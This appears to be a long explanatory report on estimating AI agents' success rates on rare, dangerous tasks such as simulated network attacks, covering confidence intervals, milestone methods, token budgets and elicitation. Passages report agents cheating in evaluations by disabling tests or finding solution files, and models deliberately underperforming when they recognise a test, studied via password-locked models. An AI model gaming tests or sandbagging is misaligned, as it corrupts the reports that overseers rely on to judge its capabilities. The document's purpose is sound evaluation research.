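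Under a uniform prior, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before testing. For pass-or-fail trials, this adds very little information: the mean estimate is the observed success rate after adding one success and one failure. After no successes in ten trials, the mean estimate is 1/12, or about 8%, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%. After 3 successes in 10, the 95% range is 11% to 61%. A uniform prior also makes comparisons easier to interpret. For the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, it gives a probability of about 90% that the newer one has the higher success rate.

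A stronger prior has more influence on the estimate. Suppose an evaluator expects a success rate of about 5%, based on earlier models and easier versions of the task, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 trials. The prior then counts as one success in 20. If the agent then succeeds in 3 of 10 real trials, the combined estimate is 4 in 30, or 13%, because the prior has twice the weight of the real trials. With 30 successes in 100 trials, the estimate would be 31 in 120, or 26%, and the prior would matter far less.

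An informative prior is a risky source of reassurance. Bowyer and colleagues use broad uniform priors so that the results determine the error bars, and they warn that a subjective prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias. For AI agents, a prior based on older models will usually put a new model's success rate too low, as it would have for "Cooling Tower", where Mythos Preview's record changed within a month. A developer who uses an informative prior should at least fix it before the test and also publish the result under a uniform prior.

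A prior can also include the possibility that the agent cannot do the task at all. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds between a success rate of zero and one of 1%. Ten failures raise the probability of inability to only about 53%, because an agent with a 1% success rate would fail all ten about 90% of the time. A hundred failures raise it to 73%. If the alternative were a 30% success rate, ten failures would raise the probability of inability to 97%.

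### More trials or more tasks

All of these intervals describe one agent on one task. A developer usually wants to know about a wider class of tasks, such as break-ins at companies that nobody has tested. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem in its February 2026 report AI 800-3. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST's announcement of the report, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (how well a model does on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions). An interval for generalized accuracy has to be wider, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty.

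Agent B, for example, always solves seven of its 70 tasks and never solves the rest. Pooling its 350 trials as if they came from one task gives an exact interval of about 7% to 14%. That is too wide for these 70 tasks, since the agent would score exactly 10% if it ran them again. But it is too narrow for similar tasks, because the 280 repeat trials add no information about new ones. Counting each task once, the agent passed 7 of 70, which gives an interval of about 4% to 20%.

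More generally, if an evaluator draws J tasks at random from some population and runs m trials on each, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for the whole population, is

B/J + W/(J × m)

where B is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance of single outcomes within a task. Extra trials per task increase m and shrink only W/(J × m). Extra tasks shrink both terms. For agent B, W is zero and B is 0.1 × 0.9, so the standard error is √(0.09/70), or 3.6 percentage points, whether each task gets five trials or five thousand. With only one task, J is 1 and the evaluator cannot even estimate B. A hundred attempts at "The Last Ones" would give a fairly good estimate of the success rate on that network, and still wouldn't show how much the rate varies from one company to another.

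Corrections for grouped data don't fully solve this when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated sets of related questions and found that even error bars adjusted for the grouping were too narrow in small samples. A Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate was the only method they tested that had the right coverage at every sample size. NIST favours a related method, which splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. This often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions about the data.

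*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Polo and Mesquita, 2026) used a realistic sample of five trials on each of 30 competition mathematics problems, and its intervals for repeated-success measures such as pass@60 were 25 to 30 percentage points wide. Putting observed success rates straight into the formula for pass@k also tends to give too low an estimate. A task with no successes in five trials gets an estimated pass@60 of zero, but if its true success rate is 2%, the chance of at least one success in 60 trials is about 70%.

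Their remedy is to estimate how success rates are distributed across all the tasks and calculate pass@k from that distribution. With ten trials per task, this method reduced the average error of a measure that averages pass@k over every k up to 60, from 5.1 points to 2.9. Counting successes directly worked better once there were as many trials as the k of interest. The method uses results from other tasks, which is reasonable for a set of mathematics problems but less safe for a dangerous task that resembles nothing else in the suite.

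An agent's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions, can limit an evaluation in the same way. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see whether model rankings would hold up under a different scaffold. They estimate that even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of those rankings by at most about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, because evaluators had tried so few scaffolds. They studied rankings, not the success rate of one agent, but trials with one scaffold still can't show what the same model would do with another.

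Some of this is official guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to run several trials per test item, use power analysis to choose the number of items, and report standard errors or intervals. However, agentic evaluations and the interpretation of results are outside its scope, and a developer whose agent succeeded in 3 of 10 trials needs help with both.

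NIST is preparing a broader guide, AI 800-2, which also covers agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft in January 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) replied that the draft treated the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own study of 14 models. Five runs are enough to show that an agent is inconsistent, but far too few to rule out rare success, since five straight failures still leave open a success rate of up to 45%.

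### When the count itself is wrong

An interval assumes the count of successes is correct, but scoring errors can raise or lower that count. A broken task or a wrong answer key makes a success count as a failure. The Princeton researchers found that incorrect answer keys in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark for agents, penalised agents that had solved the task. Cheating makes a failure count as a success. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists examples such as searching for the answers online, disabling a test that would have failed, and finding a solution file left in the environment.

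One mislabelled trial in a hundred hardly matters when the success rate is 50%, but it can decide the result when the rate is near zero. If the only success in ten trials turns out to be a cheat, the task no longer meets a one-in-ten cutoff, and the upper end of the exact interval falls from 45% to 31%. Running more trials doesn't fix faulty scoring. If the scorer wrongly accepts 1% of failures, an agent that cannot do the task at all will appear to succeed at least once in ten trials about 10% of the time, and at least once in a hundred trials about 63% of the time. Missed successes make an agent look less capable than it is. If the scorer misses half of them, an agent with a true rate of 5% has only a 22% chance of meeting the one-in-ten cutoff in ten trials, down from 40%.

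When success is rare, false successes are easier to catch than false failures, because someone can read the transcript of every apparent success. Reading ninety-nine failures takes much longer, and they may share a single cause, such as a server that never started. An evaluator can guard against that by checking that a person or a scripted solution can complete the task in the same environment. Without this check, a hundred failures might show only that the task was impossible, and the 3% bound would not be evidence about the agent.

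## Can the odds of a long task be worked out from its steps?

A long task can use up an evaluator's budget without producing a single success. Suppose a task has two steps and an agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each. It completes the task in 1 trial out of 400 on average, and a hundred trials will contain no success about 78% of the time (0.9975¹⁰⁰). The evaluator also learns very little about the second step, because about 95 of the hundred trials fail at the first. The evaluator could instead run each step separately a hundred times, see about five successes at each, and multiply the two rates. This takes roughly the same resources as a hundred full trials, since each step is only part of the task. The accuracy of the result depends on how the steps affect one another and on the consequences of a failure for the agent.

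### Compounding and the half-life

If an agent must pass all k steps of a task, and has the same chance p at each whatever happened earlier, its success rate is

pᵏ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task only 8% of the time. Small gains on single steps can therefore bring large gains on long tasks, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

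The formula can also be used to calculate the odds per step from the overall success rate. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps. If all had equal and independent odds, a 30% success rate would require 96.3% per step, and a 60% rate would require 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would then account for the whole difference between the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. But with equal odds, failed trials should end after about 12 steps on average, and the April version's seven failures averaged about 18. This suggests that the attack has a few hard steps late on, though seven failed trials are too few to be sure.

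Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, extended the idea to tasks with no agreed list of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves over some fixed length of task h, and on a task of length t it is

(1/2)^(t/h)

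The half-life h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete a quarter of its two-day tasks.

The odds of a long task can be worked out from its steps if the task is a chain of equal-length parts, each with the same independent chance of failure, and the agent must pass them all. Under this model, the agent cannot go back to repair a mistake, and an hour of one task is exactly as risky as an hour of any other. Ord claimed only that something like this was roughly true of METR's tasks, and he did not know whether it held elsewhere.

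The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon was nearly eleven times the 80% horizon.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which can describe a risk that changes over time. It raises t/h to a power κ before halving:

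(1/2)^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's half-life, with a constant risk of failure per minute, but if κ is below 1, that risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that κ was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate.

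But Hamilton could not establish which curve was right. The Weibull fitted better for seven models, and METR's logistic curve fitted better for seven others. The two curves are nearly identical for success rates between 20% and 80% but diverge outside that range. The table below gives calculated figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All three curves pass through its measured 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR's curve also passes through its 80% horizon.

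| Success rate | Task length at a constant failure rate | With a Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | With METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 52 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 50% | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 20% | 6 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| 1% | 18 hours | 63 hours | 720 hours |

The estimated task lengths differ by a factor of 40 at a 1% success rate, which may be enough for an attacker who can easily retry. The 720-hour estimate is not a reliable forecast, because METR had few tasks anywhere near that length. But the trials can't rule it out, so a horizon curve is a poor way to estimate how often an agent completes a task far beyond its 50% horizon.

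### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

An agent's average hourly risk of failure can fall as tasks get longer, even if the risk is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its average success rate drops from 72% on one-hour tasks to 56% on two-hour tasks, a loss of more than a fifth. Between ten and eleven hours, it drops only from 25% to 23%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier kind of task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

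Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve can't distinguish these explanations, however precisely METR measures it. Repeated trials of the same task can help. If the risk of failure is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at an equally hard two-hour task, since both require two hours without a failure. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the single long success should be more likely than the two short ones, and if the risk rises, it should be less likely.

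Zhao applied this test to METR's published trials and found no convincing case of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. The newer data are less clear, because nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao left out tasks whose human times were only estimates. The test also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, which METR's data can't confirm. If long tasks are harder per minute, that alone could make the risk appear to rise.

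Experiments that score each step separately give more direct evidence. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models could fail only in execution. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced the problem. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, reports that most errors occurred in a few hard steps. Both results conflict with the assumption that every step has the same odds of success, and the first also conflicts with the assumption that steps are independent.

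Repeated trials also suggest that agents tend to either succeed at a given task every time or fail every time. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated trials were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if trials were independent. An average success rate per step describes such an agent poorly, because the agent will pass nearly every step of some tasks and get stuck at the same step each time on others.

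### Starting the agent part-way through

An evaluator can avoid assuming equal odds by measuring each step. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a way to do this in 2024, which they called the milestone method. The evaluator lists subtasks, or milestones, that the agent must complete in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator prepares a state in which the earlier milestones are already complete and runs the agent from there several times. With three milestones, the estimated success rate is

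P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

The steps can differ in difficulty, and success at one can affect the next. But the prepared states must resemble those the agent would reach by itself, and there must be no other way to complete the task.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared the milestone method with full trials. They also simulated the two-step task with a 1 in 20 chance of success at each step. The milestone estimate had 9.5 times lower variance than an estimate from full trials that used about the same resources, so the typical error fell from twice the true success rate to about two-thirds of it.

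Their experiment used ten tasks of two or more steps, such as working out who had not given a present at a gift exchange. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which have long been superseded, but the experiment was meant to test whether the arithmetic worked. Each task had 100 full trials, and each milestone had 100 separate trials. In one comparison, a full trial counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the planned order. The milestone method did well here, with nine of the ten measured success rates falling within its 97.5% intervals.

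When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten measured rates fell outside the method's intervals, all above the upper limit. Some were only slightly above it, such as a task with an upper limit of 75.3% and a measured rate of 76%, itself an estimate from 100 trials. When exact intervals are used to account for uncertainty in the measured rates, the method is clearly too low on only four tasks. On one of these, a calculation about the refrigerant freon, the method's upper limit was 65%, but the agent found the right answer in 91 of 100 trials.

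The method also failed on the task with the rarest success. The agent had to modify a small program, run it and modify it again, and it reached the right final answer in 3 of 100 trials. The milestone estimate was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.3%. A developer who relied on that limit would have underestimated the agent's success rate by at least a factor of ten.

These errors tend to be underestimates because the milestones describe one route, while the true success rate includes every route. An agent might complete the steps in another order, skip one, or use a method nobody foresaw. In one of the experiment's tasks, a step had twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones could still guess correctly one time in twelve. If an agent passes the earlier milestones only 1% of the time, guessing raises its chance of getting past that step to about 9%, and the milestone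 method misses nearly all of that chance. Other routes matter more when the planned route rarely succeeds, which is exactly when evaluators want to use the method.

The method suits tasks with essentially one route. Setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of the DeepMind tasks, requires downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address, in that order. It suits breaking into a company's network much less well, since there may be several ways in and an attacker will use any that works.

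Prepared states can also make the estimate too low or too high. In the program-modifying task, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 trials, and its solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions produced the 0.1% estimate. Starting it from a solution written by a person raised the estimate to 4.3%. When the agent had to complete the milestones in order, the measured rate was 1%.

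### Why an expert's help doesn't convert to a success rate

If an agent never passes a milestone, the milestone estimate is zero. The DeepMind researchers added a method for such cases, called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes N possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that would make progress. If that action is number i on the list, the evaluator records log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. Bits measure information, and the formula is meant to count more of it when the expert has to search further down the list.

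Each bit halves the estimated success rate, so choosing the proposal ranked i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)). That is 1/2 for the top proposal, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. Because even a trivial step adds one bit, the estimate can be far too low. An agent that would pass ten easy steps almost every time gets an estimate of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, if the expert always picks the agent's top proposal.

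No formula can convert a task's number of bits into its success rate. Someone could take an easy task and add trivial steps, such as printing a greeting, until it had as many bits as a very hard task, and the two would still have very different success rates.

Højmark and colleagues found hardly any relation between the expert estimates and measured success rates on their ten tasks. On the simplest task, in which the agent had to submit a number and keep doubling it, the agent succeeded in 96% of trials, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%.

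One suggested method is to count how many of the N proposals would make progress and use that share as the step's success rate. This gave 98% on the doubling task. It worked less well on the freon task, where it gave 24% but the measured rate was 58%. The method assumes that a proposal that makes no progress can never lead to success, which is increasingly doubtful as agents get better at recovering from mistakes. Expert help may still reveal an ability that the agent seldom shows alone, but the evaluator can't use it to calculate the odds of success.

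### What a failed step erases

Even correct success rates for each step don't determine how likely a persistent attacker is to finish, because the odds also depend on what happens after a failure. An agent that must start over after a failed step needs an unbroken run of successes, while one that keeps its progress needs only enough successes in total.

Take four steps with a 10% chance each, and an attacker who can afford 40 step-attempts, meaning 40 tries at single steps. If progress is safe, the attacker finishes as soon as any four of the 40 succeed. The chance of at least four successes is

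1 − (0.9⁴⁰ + 40 × 0.1 × 0.9³⁹ + 780 × 0.1² × 0.9³⁸ + 9,880 × 0.1³ × 0.9³⁷)

or about 58%. If every failure restarts the task, the attacker needs four successes in a row. Such a run can begin at any of the first 37 attempts, and each possible run has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The chance of finishing is therefore at most 37 in 10,000, or about 0.4%.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the general case, including tasks that save progress only at certain points. The table applies these formulas to the same four steps. The middle and right columns give upper limits, which can be well above the true chance.

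| Step-attempts | Chance of finishing if progress is always safe | If progress is safe only after step two | If every failure restarts the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | at most 0.3% | at most 0.07% |
| 40 | 58% | at most 7% | at most 0.4% |
| 100 | 99% | at most 48% | at most 1% |

The same difference affects what evaluators can conclude from a record of failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues re-examined one of DeepMind's 2024 tests, which asked two early Gemini models to implement a research paper. The test had four milestones, and both models failed all ten trials at each. The DeepMind researchers reported an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single full trial. An evaluator using only full trials would need about 10,000 consecutive failures to support a limit that low with similar confidence.

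The limit is much weaker for an attacker who keeps trying. If the model's success rate at every milestone were 8.8%, there would be a 2.5% chance of forty failures in a row (0.912⁴⁰ ≈ 0.025), so the record can't rule out rates that high. At those rates, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 step-attempts if each failure restarts the task. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is above 1% after 11, so the record supports the 1% limit for only 10 step-attempts.

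More testing closes this gap very slowly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, for a million step-attempts and a completion limit of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures across four milestones if every failure restarts the task. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the evaluator would need about 16 million, which is more trials than any developer will run on a difficult task.

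Real attacks probably fall somewhere between the two extremes. A stolen password stays useful until someone changes it, but crashing a server may cut off the attacker's access. Attackers can also preserve progress themselves when practising on a private copy of the target's software, by saving the machine's state after every successful step and returning to it after a failure. They may also finish one step with one model and give the result to another. A developer who assumes that failure always restarts the task needs a reason to think users couldn't save progress in this way.

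Even within a single trial, an agent keeps some of its progress if it can retry a step until its token budget runs out. Its chance of passing the step within the trial is higher than its chance on one attempt, and confusing the two rates can make the estimated odds of the whole task wrong by a large factor.

### Are prepared states a ceiling?

These limits apply to real use only if the agent's chance at each step is never higher than its chance from the prepared state. This must hold after every possible history, including earlier failures, advice from a user and anything the agent has learned. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and they stress that milestone tests do not check it. They also rule out alternative routes and skipped milestones, which were the main causes of error in the 2024 experiment.

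Tests that start from prepared states may overestimate how well an agent would do. A person usually sets these states up neatly, whereas an agent that gets there by itself may still have its own mistakes in view, which Sinha and colleagues found makes further mistakes more likely. Using the human-written solution in the program-modifying task also gave too high an estimate. But an agent that has worked its way through a network may have noticed things that a prepared state leaves out, such as a password that also opens the next machine, and so might do better than it did in the test.

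Multiplying success rates averaged over prepared states can also give too low an estimate. Suppose the agent can break into the network at one company in ten, where it passes all four steps every time, but fails every step at the other nine. An evaluator who picks a company at random for each trial will measure 10% at every milestone, and multiplying gives 1 in 10,000. The agent's true success rate is 1 in 10, a thousand times higher, because if it passes the first step at a company, it will pass the others there too.

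An evaluator can check for this error by having the agent attempt some stretches of two or three milestones without a break. If it completes them more often than the separate rates predict, multiplying those rates gives too low an estimate. Very rare successes would still be hard to detect, but the agent in this example would complete two steps in 10% of trials instead of the predicted 1%. Twenty or thirty trials would probably reveal the difference.

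## How far could better elicitation raise a low success rate?

A success rate, whether for a whole task or one step, depends on the prompts, tools and budget as well as the model. Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance evaluators measured and what a more capable or better-funded user could get from the same model. Anthropic has made some form of the influential claim that if a model completes a task once in ten tries, someone can easily make it reliable.

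An attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success can keep going until a trial works. But each trial still fails nine times out of ten, so an attacker who gets only one attempt will probably fail. Raising the success rate of a single trial takes a larger budget, better tools, a way to pick out good answers, or more training.

### Larger budgets

A trial that runs out of tokens counts as a failure even if the agent was close to finishing. If the evaluator sets a high token cap and records how many tokens each success took, the same trials also give the success rate at every smaller budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI for seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested six models on five of the benchmarks, and the table gives the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to their cap.

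| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 12 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 12 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
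| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems.

Larger token budgets raise success rates more on hacking tasks. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared on 71 capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the average success rate. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern, with no plateau, for seven models on two simulated networks.

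AISI illustrates the stakes with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so success rises by about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If that pace somehow continued, reaching 90% would take another 11 doublings, or more than 100 billion tokens per trial. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, so getting from 5% to 30% would be quite cheap, but a trial with the budget needed to reach 90% might cost more than $20,000.

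That pattern is an average over many tasks, and individual tasks can differ widely from it. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, no model AISI tested completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every trial at 25 million tokens would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model.

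*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a rare success that became common with a larger token budget. With a cap of 115,000 output tokens, an agent passed only 1 of 48 trials on simulation-building tasks because it used up its budget before writing anything. Doubling the cap raised its passes on two of the tasks from 1 of 8 trials to 4 of 4. The instructions still gave the old cap, so the improvement came from the extra tokens, not from what the agent had read about its budget. The samples are tiny, but Fisher's exact test gives only about a 1% chance of a split this uneven if the budget made no difference.

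However, running out of tokens doesn't prove that more would help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. Doubling the limit barely changed its success rate, and the model may have been spending tokens without making progress. More tokens may also do little for the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". AISI found in April that the earlier version was still improving at 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer one levelled off before that point, at an average that was high but short of the full number of steps.

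### METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025, METR checked whether its estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon, 2 hours 42 minutes, might be far too low. It had given the model 32 million tokens per trial, METR's highest budget up to then, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried other scaffolds, which seemed to do worse than its own. With Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, the horizon was below an hour, although METR could not run that comparison on exactly the same tasks.

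METR then read failed trials by an earlier checkpoint and found seven faulty tasks, which were ambiguous or assumed tools that the agent did not have. Removing these tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because it examined only failures and so could not have found faults that helped the agent. Removing the same tasks also raised GPT-5's horizon by about 28%, so the faults had not hidden an advantage of the newer model.

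How cheating was scored mattered about as much. METR had scored 14 of 385 trials as failures because the model cheated. Counting them as successes gave a horizon of about 3 hours 48 minutes, and also dropping the faulty tasks gave 5 hours 15 minutes.

METR calculated a much longer horizon for a composite agent, which combined, for each task, the result of the agent that did best on it. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR calculated it to check that its tasks could be used to measure a horizon well above 2 hours 42 minutes, and did not present it as an estimate of what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do.

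METR calls the composite biased upward because it selects the best agent after the results are known, so luck as well as skill raises its score. Suppose ten agents each have a 20% success rate on a task and make five attempts. The best of the ten will succeed in about 2.5 attempts on average, giving the composite a success rate of nearly 50%. The composite may also include successes that came from cheating. METR does not think anyone could build an agent that performs nearly as well as the composite with only one attempt per task.

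An attacker with many attempts and a good way of recognising success could get closer to the composite by giving the same task to several models and keeping whatever worked. METR had good reason to set the composite aside, because it was assessing dangers that require reliable agents. A developer worried about attackers who can easily retry has less reason to do so.

None of these checks changed the model itself. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any methods it knew of that might have greatly improved the model, and METR relied partly on this assurance without verifying it.

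### Many answers and a checker

Sampling many answers helps only if someone can pick out the good ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a small model, given up to 10,000 attempts at each competition mathematics problem, found at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts and to 98.44% within 10,000. But two common ways of choosing an answer, taking the most frequent one and using a second model trained to score answers, stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

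Newer work still found a gap between generating a right answer and selecting it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) used 441 hard geometry problems, on which a single answer was right 24% of the time. With 16 answers per problem, at least one was right for 69% of the problems, but the study's selection method got only 38% right. Going from 8 answers to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer by nearly nine percentage points, but raised the share the selection method got right by only 0.1 points.

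A checker also has to be more accurate when success is rarer. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers the checker accepts 90 of the 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the checker accepts 9 of the 10 right answers and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 15% of the accepted answers are right.

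Feedback from a perfect checker can improve the search for answers as well as the final choice among them. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within a trial, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The figures without feedback still overstate the models' performance, because a trial counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

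Hacking often supplies its own checker, but a novice following laboratory instructions may have none.

Splitting a fixed token budget between many attempts also has a drawback, because each attempt gets fewer tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short trials still solved 61% of the questions, compared with 42% for one long trial with the same total budget. But on FrontierMath the figures were 65% and 63%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten trials than with one. Someone with 100 million tokens for "The Last Ones" would presumably do better with one long trial than with ten trials of 10 million, none of which would be likely to finish.

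### Training a hidden ability back out

A model can also score below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms, or because its training taught it to imitate someone less skilled. More tokens and retries won't necessarily help in these cases. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily have recognised its tasks as tests. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, but considered this weak evidence.

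In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could recover abilities that a model has but does not show. They trained small models, long since superseded, to answer well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password by fine-tuning the models (training them further on a comparatively small set of examples).

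On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a mediocre model helped less, no matter how many the researchers used.

The researchers also tried training each model on its own best answers, which requires a way to check answers but no expert. In each round, they had the model produce 640 answers, scored them, and trained it on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, it had recovered most of its ability to write code and explain errors in code. It did worse at mathematics, where the weak model it imitated gave few good answers to select from.

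A 10% success rate is a useful place to start in this procedure because a batch of 640 answers then contains about 64 correct ones, just enough to fill the training set. At 1%, the batch contains about six, so the other 58 training examples would be wrong answers, and at zero all 64 would be wrong.

Fine-tuning probably works better in these experiments than it would in natural cases. The researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it, and the weak model had learned to imitate the strong one's answers, so it made a serious attempt at each problem. In a separate toy experiment, models that had learned the password rule from scratch needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Elicitation also can't recover an ability that an agent lacks.

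### Why the first 1% may matter most

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good attempts. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, say eight, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that task. The table shows how often a group of eight contains both a success and a failure.

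| Success rate | Groups of eight that teach the model something |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 125 |
| 1% | about 1 in 13 |
| 10% | 57% |
| 20% | 83% |

Raising the success rate from 0% to 1% may matter more than raising it from 10% to 20%, even though the increase is ten times smaller. The main reason is that the smaller increase makes training possible at all, while the larger one makes it somewhat more efficient.

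A simple model shows how long the early stage could last. Suppose one adjustable number θ sets the success rate, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Changing θ slightly changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). Basic reinforcement learning moves θ in proportion to that slope, so p grows at a rate proportional to

p²(1 − p)²

The time needed to go from one success rate to another is the integral of 1/(p²(1 − p)²) between them. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 3.6 times as long as going from 10% to 90%, and going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 34 times as long as going from 10% to 90%. In this model, an agent that starts at 1% or lower therefore spends most of the time needed to reach 90% on getting to 10%. If p starts at exactly zero, it never rises. These ratios shouldn't be taken literally, because real models have billions of parameters and some training methods rescale the rewards to speed up the early stage.

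Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested something close to this argument. They used four reinforcement learning methods to train a small language model to find the path between two points in a star-shaped network. On a network with three branches of length three, the model started at a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods taught it to solve the task. On a network with ten branches of length ten, its success rate started at zero and stayed there with all four methods, including some designed for tasks with very few successes.

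The larger puzzle was also harder, so the two tests differed in more than their starting rate. But the model could learn it. When Prakash and Buvanesh filled half the training data with networks of five branches of length five, the model eventually learned to solve the large ones too, using the ordinary method. A model trained only on the medium-sized networks reached about 65% on the large ones.

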